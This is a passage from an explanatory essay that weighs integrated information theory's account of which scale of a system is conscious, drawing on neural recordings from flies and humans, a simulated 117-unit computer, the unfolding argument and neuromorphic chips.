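Global workspace theory, for example, associates consciousness with a structure that shares information among many specialised systems in the brain. The structure would usually still be a workspace without one of its neurons. If the structures with and without that neuron are both conscious, conscious systems overlap. If only the largest workspace is conscious, then whether a workspace is conscious depends on what it is attached to. Counting only the smallest as conscious would avoid both results, but then a child's consciousness could hardly grow along with its brain.

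Mørch would reject the third claim. On this proposal, matter has simple forms of consciousness, and a fundamental law fuses them into a single experience when a system reaches a maximum. Blackmon objects that AB and AB* would still differ. The proposal also faces what Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, calls the coarse-graining problem. Fusion is part of the view that consciousness is the inner nature of everything physical. But if experience reflects only the states of the selected macro units, as IIT implies, the finer physical detail seems to have no inner nature. Mørch suggests modifying either exclusion or IIT's rule for choosing the grain.

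### Allowing more than one conscious scale

Blackmon would drop exclusion and allow overlapping systems to be conscious, so AB and AB* could both have experiences. He cites the Wada test as evidence. In this test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time before brain surgery. With the left hemisphere anaesthetised, one patient looked at objects and later remembered having no words for them. According to Blackmon, the part of the brain that noticed the loss must already have been conscious when it was part of the larger conscious system.

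IIT's proponents can say that the complex shrank to the working hemisphere and later expanded again. Blackmon objects that this hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be a different system. The second option doesn't seem so bad, since a hemisphere could keep traces of experiences it helped to produce without having had a separate experience of its own. The test is therefore compatible with overlap but gives little reason to prefer it.

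Without exclusion, dreamless sleep also needs another explanation, since a sleeping brain still has some integrated information. Under IIT, the large complex breaks up during dreamless sleep because smaller systems then have higher scores. If any positive score were enough, the whole sleeping brain would still be conscious. Mørch suggests that its experience might be too dim to remember, but admits that this may seem ad hoc.

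A more restrictive option is to count only local maxima, systems with a higher φs than any slightly different system. This would exclude a brain minus one neuron but might include a cell, a body and a society, since *Only what exists can cause* suggests that all three are likely to be local maxima. It might also give one system several conscious scales, since the fission yeast model has several local maxima of Φ. Whether a system is a local maximum would still depend on its surroundings, because a small change next to it could give a slightly larger system a higher φs.

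The physiologist Denis Noble argues in his principle of biological relativity (2012) that there is no reason, in advance, to give one level of a living system causal priority over the others. In the heart's pacemaker cells, for instance, ion channels change the voltage across the cell membrane, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. If an experimenter holds the voltage fixed, the rhythm stops, so neither the channels nor the whole cell produces it alone. Noble's principle is about causation in biology, not about which levels are conscious. IIT's proponents could also reply that they calculate which level wins instead of assuming it in advance. But if causes at several levels depend on one another like this, a higher φs at one level is a poor reason to deny causal power to the others.

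These positions lead to very different conclusions about a thought experiment the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. In it, each person in China does the job of one neuron, so that together they reproduce the workings of a brain.

| Rule | The nation | Its people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the maximum | Conscious if its φs is higher than that of every overlapping system, including each citizen's brain | Lose their own experiences if the nation is conscious |
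| Every local maximum | Conscious if no slightly different group scores higher | Remain conscious |
| Every system with φs above 0 | Conscious, as are a vast number of smaller groups | Remain conscious |
| No privileged level | Has real causal power, but may or may not be conscious | Have real causal power too, with consciousness decided separately |

An actual nation presumably has far less integrated information than a brain, so under IIT its citizens are conscious and the nation is not. But if Block's nation had more integrated information than any of its citizens' brains, the citizens could go on working and talking without having any experiences. That result is at least as hard to accept as a nation with a mind.

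Roelofs, whose *Combining Minds* considers groups of people and even galaxies, makes the overlapping view less strange by distinguishing a subject from a person. A nation might have an experience in some minimal sense without having a coherent psychology. The view also raises moral questions, which are harder to avoid. The philosopher Jonathan Simon argues that it implies people with more neurons contain more overlapping minds and so matter more, which he considers absurd. Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo reply that if many overlapping subjects share one pain, there may still be only one pain to count. That reply does not help if neurons and minicolumns support separate experiences in the same tissue, because there could then be two pains.

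## Finding the scale in a brain

IIT's rule that only the maximum counts leads to an unusual prediction about brains. If a stretch of cortex is conscious at a single grain, its experience can change only when one of its intrinsic units changes state at that unit's own update grain. Other changes in the tissue should not affect the experience, even if they affect the brain.

### What should and should not change an experience

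Marshall and colleagues give the example of a film shown at 30 frames per second. The viewer is conscious of the motion but not of individual neurons firing individual spikes. Nobody has calculated φs for cortex at any grain, so the suggestion that the units are minicolumns updating about every 30 milliseconds is an assumption.

Because IIT allows a unit only two states, the prediction is stricter than it first seems. Suppose a minicolumn counts as on when its neurons fire at least 40 spikes in 30 milliseconds. (Nobody knows the real mapping, so this one is invented.)

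| Change within 30 milliseconds | State of the unit | Predicted experience |
|---|---|---|
| 45 spikes, first spread out and then bunched together | Stays on | Same |
| 45 spikes become 60 | Stays on | Same |
| 40 spikes become 39 | Switches off | Different |

A difference of one spike could then change the experience when a difference of 15 does not. This is surprising, because many neurons in the visual cortex fire faster as an image gains contrast, and people see the contrast change. IIT's proponents would have to attribute the change in experience to a change in which units are on, perhaps because different minicolumns switch on at different firing rates. In 2016 they illustrated the theory with groups of neurons that had three states (low firing, high firing and bursts) over about 100 milliseconds, so the prediction has narrowed since then.

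A complex can also mix units of different grains. Thirty milliseconds might then be right for only some of a brain's intrinsic units, and there would be no single time step to look for.

### An experiment that could count against the theory

A proper test would have two stages. In the first, the experimenter would find the grain without asking anyone about their experience. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons respond to light, so the experimenter can switch them on or off while recording how others respond. With enough of these interventions, the experimenter could estimate a TPM for single neurons, calculate TPMs for minicolumns and other groups, and see which grain has the highest φs.

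In the second stage, the experimenter alters the activity of the same tissue and compares the subject's reports. Some alterations switch a macro unit on or off. Others move or add just as many spikes but leave every macro unit in the same state. IIT predicts that only the first kind changes the experience. The theory would lose support if subjects reliably noticed the second kind, or if their experience followed the states of a grain with a lower φs more closely than those of the grain with the highest φs.

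The order of the stages matters. If researchers skipped the first stage and found that people notice a 5-millisecond shift in spike timing, IIT's proponents could conclude that the grain is finer than 30 milliseconds. They would then be using the theory to measure the grain, so no result could refute the theory.

Even with both stages, the second kind of alteration is hard to achieve. Macro states depend on a sliding window, so moving 45 spikes from the start of a 30-millisecond window to its end doesn't change that window's state but can change the state of the window that begins 15 milliseconds later. A micro difference that doesn't change the current macro state can also affect what happens next. In the pair of noisy AND units, for example, α is off whether both units are off or only A is on, but it is slightly more likely to turn on next in the second case. If an experience changed a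 moment later for this reason, that would be consistent with IIT.

People's reports are also imperfect evidence of what they experience. Under IIT, spike timing can affect the rest of the brain, so it could change what a person says or which button they press without changing their experience. A person might also fail to notice a real change in their experience. A few odd reports would therefore prove little, but a reliable pattern across several kinds of report would be much harder to dismiss.

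### Looking for a peak in fly brains

Leung and Tsuchiya's (2022) fruit fly study, *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, is the closest anyone has come to the first stage. They believe it was the first to use IIT directly to look for a timescale of consciousness in neural data. They used Φ, the measure from IIT 3.0, and searched only across time steps.

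Leung and Tsuchiya first checked whether Φ could recover a known timescale from continuous signals. They simulated two noisy elements that affected each other exactly 10 time steps later, and only when the sending element's value was above a threshold. They ran the simulation 10 times for 20,000 steps and labelled each value on or off, depending on whether it was above the element's median. They then lengthened the time step, τ, in two ways:

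- Skipping relates the state now to the state τ steps later and ignores everything in between.
- Downsampling averages the signal over windows of τ steps and relates each window to the next.

Both methods gave the highest Φ at 10 steps. Skipping also gave lower peaks at about 60 and 360 steps, although the simulation had only one delay.

The main peak stayed at about 10 steps when Leung and Tsuchiya introduced each of two complications. First, they let the delay vary randomly between 9 and 11 steps, which gives the system a more complicated memory. The highest Φ from skipping fell from about 0.13 to 0.025. Second, they added a third element and calculated Φ from only two of the three. The values fell about tenfold with both methods.

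So Φ can reveal the delay in a system that has one clear delay. This is easier than finding a macro unit in IIT's current sense. The simulated elements do not interact over a single step, so almost any measure of interaction should be higher over 10 steps. Skipping steps also doesn't build a macro unit, because it discards the states in between instead of combining them.

The fly data were local field potentials, voltages that sum the electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode. A row of electrodes recorded 15 channels across the brain of each of 13 flies, both awake and under anaesthesia. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, a 2021 study of the same recordings, had used a fixed time step of 4 milliseconds and found lower Φ under anaesthesia. Leung and Tsuchiya calculated Φ for each fly's 105 pairs of channels and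 repeated this at exponentially increasing time steps.

| | Skipping | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Highest at 10 steps | Highest at 10 steps |
| Φ in awake flies | Highest at the shortest steps | Highest at the longest steps |
| Φ in anaesthetised flies | Highest at the shortest steps | Highest at the longest steps |
| Ratio of awake to anaesthetised Φ | Peak at about 5 milliseconds | Highest at the shortest step |

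Anaesthesia lowered Φ at every time step but did not change its trend. Φ, the quantity to be maximised under IIT, had no intermediate peak in either condition, while the ratio had one only when skipping was used.

The peak in the ratio was statistically significant but shallow. On the graph it seemed to lie between 8 and 16 milliseconds, but the curve Leung and Tsuchiya fitted peaks at about 5 milliseconds. If their logarithms are natural, the fitted ratio rises from about 1.54 at 1 millisecond to only 1.63 at the peak.

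They used anaesthesia as a baseline because any trend that remains when a fly is unconscious presumably has a cause other than consciousness. This is a reasonable way to remove artefacts, but IIT selects the grain with the highest Φ, not the one at which anaesthesia makes the most difference. Suppose Φ were 10, 8 and 4 at three time steps in an awake fly, and 8, 5 and 3 in an anaesthetised one. The ratio of awake to anaesthetised Φ would be highest at the second step, at 1.6, but IIT would select the first. The ratio might peak only because the anaesthetic disrupts interactions that have a particular delay.

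Leung and Tsuchiya point out that 5 milliseconds lies between two timescales. Signals take a few milliseconds to travel between connected neurons, and flies' eyes stop following a flickering light at about 57 flashes per second, or 18 milliseconds per flash. They suggest that skipping may measure how long one part of the brain takes to affect another, while downsampling measures how long the relevant states last. A brain could have several timescales of each kind. This may explain why the methods disagree, but would also make it harder to tell which method finds the grain that IIT is about.

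### Emergence in human recordings

Researchers have since looked for emergence in human brains, mostly with measures other than φs. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to compress many signals into a few macro variables and predict how those variables change. The network searches for the compression with the highest EI.

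The network's human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. One set of recordings came from people watching the same film clip, and the other from 50 people at rest. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, the best macro description of the resting brains had seven dimensions, and the signals with the largest weights came from many different areas. An fMRI scanner typically takes a second or two to image the whole brain, so this result can't help decide between 30 and 100 milliseconds. A macro variable that draws on many areas is also very different from a minicolumn.

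*Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (2025) tested the method on simulated brains. *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* (Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues, 2026) then used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, in fourteen healthy adults. Four were given the anaesthetic propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. All became unresponsive, but those given ketamine later described dreamlike experiences. The others reported none, apart from one person who had a vague sensation under xenon.

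Milinkovic and colleagues looked for informational closure in the activity of 46 brain regions, which they estimated from 61 scalp channels. They searched for patterns with two to nine dimensions, choosing those for which knowing the activity of the separate regions added as little as possible to what the pattern's own past predicted about its future. The less the regions added, the more emergent the pattern was. They repeated the search from 100 random starting points for each person, condition and number of dimensions.

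Propofol and xenon, the drugs that removed reportable experience, raised emergence above its waking level at every number of dimensions, while ketamine lowered it. But the searches' results agreed less often under propofol and xenon, as if the brain had many roughly equal patterns instead of one dominant pattern. Ketamine caused no reliable drop in agreement. Milinkovic and colleagues conclude that the amount of emergence is a poor guide to the level of consciousness and that its organisation may matter more.

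These samples are small, and the main test compares 100 searches of a person's waking data with 100 searches of the same person's data under anaesthesia. The searches are independent but all use the same recordings, so running more of them reduces uncertainty about what the algorithm finds in those recordings but provides no new evidence about other people. In a test that used people as the unit of analysis, the three drugs did not differ significantly overall after correction for multiple comparisons, although xenon and ketamine differed from each other at every number of dimensions.

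The result also depends on the measure. Milinkovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which emergence based on synergy was greater in wakefulness than in states of reduced consciousness, the reverse of their result for propofol and xenon. The two findings are compatible because synergy and closure are different properties. Neither finding shows which grain has the highest φs. The finest units in the EEG study are whole regions, each with perhaps hundreds of millions of neurons, and the method allows many emergent patterns to exist at once.

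### What a recording leaves out

Nobody has a complete micro TPM for any brain, and Marshall and colleagues accept that researchers never will. They say the theory can at most offer "heuristic guidance" towards likely complexes and units, with many assumptions and approximations.

Estimating even a coarse TPM requires a lot of data. Fifteen on-off channels have 32,768 joint states. A minute of recording at one sample per millisecond contains about 60,000 transitions, fewer than two per state on average. A real brain would also visit some states often and others never. Two channels have only four states, which makes the probabilities much easier to estimate. But a search limited to pairs can't find a complex with three or more units, and it leaves out nearly all of the brain.

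Pooling data over a longer period creates another problem, because the calculation assumes that the TPM stays the same. Marshall and colleagues call this assumption merely convenient and expect a real system's TPM to change with every update. A recording long enough to fill in the TPM would then average over many different TPMs.

The fly recordings also came from observation, not intervention. Two channels may be correlated because one affects the other or because a third area drives both. Leung and Tsuchiya did not try to tell these cases apart by analyzing only the moments when the other channels were in one particular state, because that would have left too few observations.

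An analyst must also search for the weakest place to cut a system. Toker and Sommer (2019) point out in *Information integration in large brain networks* that the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the size of the network. Even 15 channels can be divided into groups in more than a billion ways. The analyst would have to repeat the search for every set of units at every grain, and the number of these candidates is huge.

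Toker and Sommer propose using spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in a network, to guess the weakest cut from the correlations between signals. This shortcut makes large networks manageable, but it applies to a measure of integrated information that they estimate from recordings, which is a proxy for φs. To compare grains, a researcher would need to know that the proxy and the shortcut were about as accurate at one grain as at another. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake a difference in error for a difference in integration.

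Having few observations of a state can produce this kind of bias, because chance makes the state's estimated probabilities look closer to 0 or 1, which tends to raise Φ. Leung and Tsuchiya considered this as an explanation for their trends, but were puzzled that the trends for skipping and downsampling went in opposite directions. One possible reason is that their downsampled windows overlapped. They started a window at every possible point, which kept the number of transitions high, but long windows that start a millisecond apart contain almost the same data. The number of independent observations would still have fallen as the windows grew, which might explain why Φ rose with downsampling but not with skipping.

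### How an electrode can create a peak

The volume of tissue an electrode records from is itself a scale, and it can produce a peak that doesn't exist in the brain. Suppose a group of neurons has activity that changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.98 between one millisecond and the next. An electrode records this group along with neighbouring neurons whose activity is unrelated to the group's and independent from one millisecond to the next. The neighbours contribute as much variance as the group to the signal from a narrow electrode, and four times as much to the signal from a wide one.

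The analyst averages the voltage over a window, labels the window on if the average is above the median, and scores the result as a single unit with the earlier φs formula. If all the signals follow a normal distribution, the scores are:

| Window (milliseconds) | Group alone | Narrow electrode | Wide electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
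| 16 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The group itself scores highest at 1 millisecond, but the narrow electrode gives a peak at 8 milliseconds and the wide one at 16. The unrelated activity hides the group's in short windows, and the group has had time to change in long ones. Neither 8 nor 16 milliseconds has any special role in the group. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a similar effect with EI, where adding noise to the observations increased the measured causal emergence. A researcher could check for this by recording the same tissue with electrodes of different sizes and seeing whether the peak moves.

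Electrodes can also make unconnected neurons look integrated. Suppose neurons A, B and C each keep their state with probability 0.9 and have no effect on one another. One electrode is on when A or B is active, and a second is on when B or C is active. When the first electrode is on, it stays on with probability 0.94 if the second is also on and 0.91 if the second is off, because the second electrode's state carries information about B. When both are on, the pair of electrodes has a φs of about 0.035, while any two of the neurons have a φs of 0. Two electrodes too far apart to share a neuron would also have a φs of 0, so the tissue would seem to form integrated systems about as large as the region each electrode records from.

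EEG is especially prone to this because every scalp channel records a mixture of many areas. Milinkovic and colleagues acknowledge that leakage between neighbouring regions can inflate correlations. They argue that its effect on their main results should be small because they reduced it with a spatial filter, used large regions and compared each person's brain with itself. That helps with comparisons between wakefulness and anaesthesia, but would not remove a false peak present in both.

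### Evidence from the timing of experience

For now, the main evidence for 30 milliseconds is that people tend to merge stimuli that are closer together than that. This fits IIT, but it also fits any theory in which the brain needs time to process a stimulus. The limit may also arise outside the part of the brain that supports consciousness. The figure of 57 flashes per second for flies, for example, comes from the electrical response of the eye. In humans, the flicker limit changes with the size and brightness of the light and with how much else the person has to attend to.

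The sources for the estimate support it less than one might expect. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2018 review by the psychologist Peter White, who asked whether perception consists of discrete frames and concluded that the evidence does not consistently favour any one duration. Hearing further complicates the estimate, because listeners can detect a silent gap of 2 or 3 milliseconds in a noise, and a delay of tens of microseconds between the ears changes where a sound seems to come from. IIT can accommodate this, because early stages of hearing could turn a tiny timing difference into a difference in which cortical units are active. If so, the shortest interval people can detect need not match the update grain, in hearing or in vision.

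Other critics think IIT's estimates are too short. *Time consciousness*, a 2021 paper on what theories of consciousness leave out, notes that IIT's proponents first estimated that an experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds, and later a few tens to a few hundred. Both figures are at the low end of what research on the experienced moment suggests. The paper also objects that IIT treats this moment as an instant without duration, although people seem to experience a present that lasts. Someone listening to a melody hears each note as following the ones before it, which is hard to explain if every experience is a separate snapshot.

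In *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2025), IIT proponents Renzo Comolatti, Matteo Grasso and Tononi reply to this kind of worry. They argue that the feeling that time flows comes from the structure of causes and effects that a system specifies in a single state. They propose that the substrate is a directed grid, a set of units connected mainly in one direction, so that the units stand for earlier and later moments within one experience. On this account, a state that lasts 30 milliseconds could support an experience of a much longer present.

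This is a coherent answer to the objection about duration, but it means that the length of the felt present is not evidence for or against a 30-millisecond grain. The remaining support for that grain is the claim that stimuli merge when they arrive within one update, and the evidence from hearing weakens that claim.

The largest experimental test of IIT so far did not address the grain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature* that tested IIT against global workspace theory. It measured brain activity in 256 people who looked at images for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. IIT correctly predicted that some areas at the back of the brain would stay active for as long as the image was visible. It also predicted sustained synchronisation among those areas, which the consortium did not find. Neither result helps to decide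 whether the units are neurons or minicolumns, because the predictions concerned whole areas of cortex and even the shortest image lasted more than 16 updates of 30 milliseconds.

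## Finding the scale in a computer chip

Because engineers design a chip's logic, an analyst can derive its TPM from the circuit diagram. This avoids one of the main difficulties with brains, whose TPMs have to be estimated from recordings. Unlike brains, chips also raise the question of whether a conscious scale could exist in software. Suppose a computer simulates a brain neuron by neuron, so that the simulated neurons affect one another just as the real ones do. If φs were highest with the simulated neurons as the units, IIT would imply that the computer had much the same experience as the brain.

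IIT's proponents have long expected φs to peak elsewhere. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch suspected that such a computer would break up into many tiny complexes at the very fast time scale of its clock, because a logic gate exchanges signals with only a few others, whereas a cortical neuron exchanges them with thousands. They also pointed out that simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. That comparison supports their view only if consciousness is more like gravity than like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator really does add. The case against conscious software therefore depends on calculating φs for an actual design.

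### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues made this calculation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025) for a very small computer that simulates a target system of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S.

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer, which has 117 units and resembles a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which memory holds both the program and the data. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. Other registers hold the target's TPM as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the current state with the program to find the next state. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change, which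 happens only once every eight updates. Those eight updates simulate one step of the target. The target and the computer go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

Their causal structures are very different. (Φ in the table is IIT 4.0's quantity of consciousness.)

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above 0 | 0 |
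| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The result held across the system's states. Findlay and colleagues then loaded a program for another target, W, X, Y and Z, which follows Rule 110. In Rule 110, a cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states, and a long enough row of such cells can carry out any computation. The new target's causal structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's own structure hardly changed. According to Marshall and colleagues, one could enlarge the computer to simulate any system and it would still break up in the same way.

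### Why larger units don't recover the simulation

A defender of conscious software could say that single gates are the wrong scale. An analyst could instead treat the hardware behind each of P′, Q′, R′ and S′ as one macro unit with an update grain of eight. If these four macro units had the target's TPM, they would also have its φs. Marshall and colleagues report that macro units fail to reproduce the target's structure, because the computer's intrinsic units don't correspond to its functions and because bottlenecks in the design prevent a complex with high Φ. With the 2026 procedure for macro units, an analyst can see in more detail where the attempt fails.

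One obstacle is that the four simulated units share hardware. The same multiplexer helps compute the next state of all four, but IIT's rule against double counting allows it to be part of only one macro unit. Leaving it in the background doesn't help, because a background unit can carry signals for only one macro unit, and the analyst replaces its inputs from the other macro units with noise. Suppose P should come on when exactly one of Q and R is on, and the analyst assigns the multiplexer to Q. The multiplexer then receives Q's real state and a coin flip in place of R's, so P comes on half the time whatever Q and R are doing. The macro TPM therefore shows no influence of Q or R on P, although the computer still calculates P correctly.

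Merging the whole computer into one macro unit would avoid sharing, but a single on-off unit can't represent the target's 16 states. The merger would also break the rules, because the computer as a whole has a φs of 0.

An engineer could remove the sharing by building a separate copy of the circuits for each simulated unit. Each copy would then have to be maximally irreducible within, which weak integration could prevent. If a program register sends its bit to the multiplexer and gets nothing back, any block that contains both has a φs of 0. Removing the register from the block might leave a loop with some integration, but the loop would need a higher φs than any of its parts. A memory cell that keeps its bit 99 times in 100 has a φs of 0.98 ibits by the earlier formula. Whether a loop containing that cell exceeded this value would depend on the design.

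Bottlenecks also limit the φs of larger systems. Suppose two halves of a chip have a million gates each and communicate through one wire in each direction, with each wire ending at a single gate. Cutting one wire loses at most 1 ibit, which is tiny relative to the trillion possible connections in that direction. Because of how IIT selects the minimum partition, the φs of the whole chip can't exceed about 4 ibits.

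Memory causes a different problem, because a computer stores a value and reads it later. When the analyst calculates P's next state, the rule against double counting preserves Q's real state only at the start of the macro step. If P's circuits read Q's register at the third of the eight updates, they get noise, so the calculation leaves out Q's delayed influence on P.

The program can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a macro unit contains the program registers, but the analyst reads its state only from P′. Setting the macro unit to "on" then means setting the program registers to every possible combination equally often. A transition table for four deterministic units has 64 entries, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible programs. For every program that turns P on next, another turns it off, so P is equally likely to be on or off next. The analyst can preserve the program's contents by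 leaving it in the background and assigning it to one macro unit, but this doesn't solve the problems of shared circuits and delayed reading.

An engineer could solve these problems too, for instance by giving P a buffer that copies Q at the first update. But each change makes the machine less like a stored-program computer and more like a set of separate, integrated devices wired together like the target. The obstacles come from the architecture and don't depend on the machine being made of silicon.

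### Why causal emergence can give a different answer

Under causal emergence 2.0, a computer's gates, its machine code (the instructions its processor carries out directly) and its operating system can all be contributing scales. The obstacles above don't apply, because the analyst groups states of the whole system and doesn't have to build units. The small computer has 2¹¹⁷ states, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵. An analyst could fix the program and the clock, then sort the remaining states into 16 groups by the contents of the four data registers. Over a full cycle of eight updates, the groups follow the target's TPM exactly and so have the same CP. All four registers depend on one multiplexer, but the analyst doesn't have to assign it to any of them.

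The two programmes also differ over integration. Suppose a chip contains two unconnected circuits, each with a register that flips at every step and two scratch bits that always reset to 0. The chip has 64 states, but only four can occur after a step, so its CP is 2/6, or 0.33. Grouping the states by the contents of the two registers gives four macro states and a CP of 1. According to causal emergence 2.0, this description of the two circuits as one machine adds something to the finer ones. In IIT, however, the two registers together have a φs of 0 because neither affects the other. They count as two separate systems, each with a φs of 1 ibit by the earlier formula.

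The two programmes conflict only for someone who thinks that contributing to causation is enough for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues expect φs to have local maxima at useful levels of organisation. They call the units at these levels extrinsic units, since they matter to someone manipulating or observing the system. A chip's gates could be extrinsic units, and perhaps its larger functional parts could be too. Causal emergence 2.0 makes no claim about which scales are conscious, so someone could accept both that an operating system contributes to causation and that the computer has no experience at that scale.

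### From 117 units to a real chip

The result for the small computer supports some conclusions much better than others. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* aims to show that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and if IIT is true, one clear example is enough to show this. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses systems that behave identically but have different causal structures. It cites the result as evidence against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

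The claim that no standard computer has a complex with high Φ is much broader. It depends on a general argument from shared circuits and bottlenecks, because searching every grouping is infeasible even for eight units. The argument is plausible for machines with one processor, but the chips that run large AI models have thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, and researchers would need to show that no grouping of those forms a complex with high Φ either. Tononi and Boly say that IIT's postulates are already enough to prove that present-day computers would not be "phenomenally equivalent" to people, even if they did everything people do. That is weaker than saying computers have no experience, since a chip could have an experience unlike any human's.

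Another objection is that a chip can be described in finer detail than a circuit diagram gives. A typical memory cell on a processor has six transistors, and each transistor contains a vast number of atoms. Neighbouring wires affect each other through electric fields, and all the gates share a power supply. These influences are weak, and engineers try to suppress them. But IIT requires a complete model of the finest units, and even a slight influence can determine whether a group qualifies as a macro unit.

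Proponents can reply that a finer model would not separate the simulated neurons, because if one multiplexer serves them all, so do its transistors. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that the physical computer will break up into many parts regardless of the software it runs. This is a good reason to doubt that any scale of the chip matches the simulated brain, but it doesn't establish the highest φs in the chip, because a piece of silicon might form a complex unrelated to the program.

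The revised φs makes the circuit diagram even less suitable. Both the target and the computer are deterministic, so their intrinsic effect differentiation is 0, and so is their revised φs. Grouping units into macro units doesn't change this, because a macro unit's constituents must have a φs above 0. Under the revised formula, neither system contains a complex at any scale, so the target would be no more conscious than its simulation.

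Marshall and colleagues could repeat the comparison with controlled randomness in both systems. Real chips have some randomness, but very little of it reaches the logic. If a billion gates each made one error in 10¹⁵ updates, the intrinsic effect differentiation of the whole would be about 0.0000014 ibits. Under the revised formula, φs would more likely peak among noisier physical parts than among gates or anything built from them. This would still count against software being conscious, but for a different reason from the one the 117-unit computer illustrates.

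### Systems that behave identically

Even with a complete calculation of φs, testing the result would remain a problem. The best-known objection is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. In a recurrent network, signals can return to the units that sent them. An engineer can build a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, that matches the recurrent network's inputs and outputs over any limited period. For example, 100 steps of a four-unit system become 100 layers of four units, with each layer calculating the next step. The original may have a high φs, but the unfolded network as a whole has a φs of 0.

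Suppose both networks control robots that describe what they see. The robots would give the same answers to every question during that period, but IIT implies that only one of them has the experience it describes. Researchers usually learn about experience from what a subject says or does, and that evidence could not show that IIT is right about the two robots. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside the scope of science.

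The objection applies to choosing the scale at which to analyze a computer. A chip produces the same output whether its complexes consist of gates, groups of gates or simulated neurons. If the chip reported a toothache, its program would produce that report in every case, so the report couldn't show which units, if any, supported an experience.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020), by Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, generalises the problem. To test a theory of consciousness, a researcher uses it to predict a system's experience from its internal workings, then compares the prediction with the experience inferred from the system's reports. If the workings can change while the reports stay the same, the theory's predictions will conflict with the reports for some pair of systems. If workings and reports always change together, no experiment can falsify the theory. This second result is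 a problem for those who define consciousness by behaviour, so rejecting IIT doesn't remove the difficulty.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun responded in 2019 that the unfolding argument relies on a functionalist or behaviourist view of the evidence. People know their own experience directly, and neuroscientists can study how it changes with the brain's causal structure. Marshall and colleagues similarly propose to test IIT in healthy adults, whose consciousness they regard as certain, and to extend it to machines only with as much confidence as those tests justify.

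Extending IIT from people to machines seems reasonable, since astronomers also apply laws tested nearby to places they can't visit. But astronomers can often check their extension against light from the distant object, and nobody has an equivalent check for a chip. Tests in people have not yet established even the grain of the brain. IIT's conclusions about computers can therefore be no more certain than its account of human consciousness, and are probably less certain. A functionalist who attributes experience to the same computer has no behavioural test for it either.

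### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of nervous systems, such as processing in many places at once and communicating by brief pulses. IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in such chips. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if it satisfied IIT's postulates and had a very similar causal structure.

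A chip described as "neuromorphic" may not have such a structure. SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester, runs its neurons as software on ordinary processor cores. In IBM's TrueNorth chip, one circuit updates the 256 neurons of a core in turn. In both designs, neurons share parts. BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg, is a better candidate because it has analogue circuits that physically imitate individual neurons.

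Marshall and colleagues propose to program a neuromorphic system, such as BrainScaleS, to imitate a simple target, and then compare the complexes of the two. They say the hardware might have no significant causal structure of its own, a rich structure unrelated to the task, or a rich structure that resembles the target's. The comparison would be harder than the one with the 117-unit computer, because a densely connected network lacks the bottlenecks that allow mathematical shortcuts and so requires something much closer to the full search. They would therefore have to approximate φs, after checking the approximations on networks small enough for an exact answer.

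In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan challenges IIT's verdict on simulated brains with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that respond to signals in the same way. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that nothing has changed. Engineers later move the work of all the devices to one conventional computer. According to IIT, the person's experience would be gone by then, although their behaviour would never have revealed the loss.

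The 2026 rules suggest that the loss could come before the last step, when the neurons begin to share a processor. If each replacement is a tiny stored-program computer with a φs of 0 as a whole, it can't be a macro unit, even though it does one neuron's job and shares nothing. The analyst also can't treat its output as the unit and leave its processor in the background, because Marshall and colleagues don't allow background units to combine the effects of several units. The inside of each device therefore matters as well as the wiring between the neurons.

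IIT's proponents can accept this consequence, since they already deny that a system's behaviour is enough to establish whether it is conscious. But it still counts considerably against the theory. Two replacement neurons could respond identically to every signal and differ only in how their internal circuits do the calculation, yet only one of them could belong to a conscious system.

### Uses of the verdict in 2026

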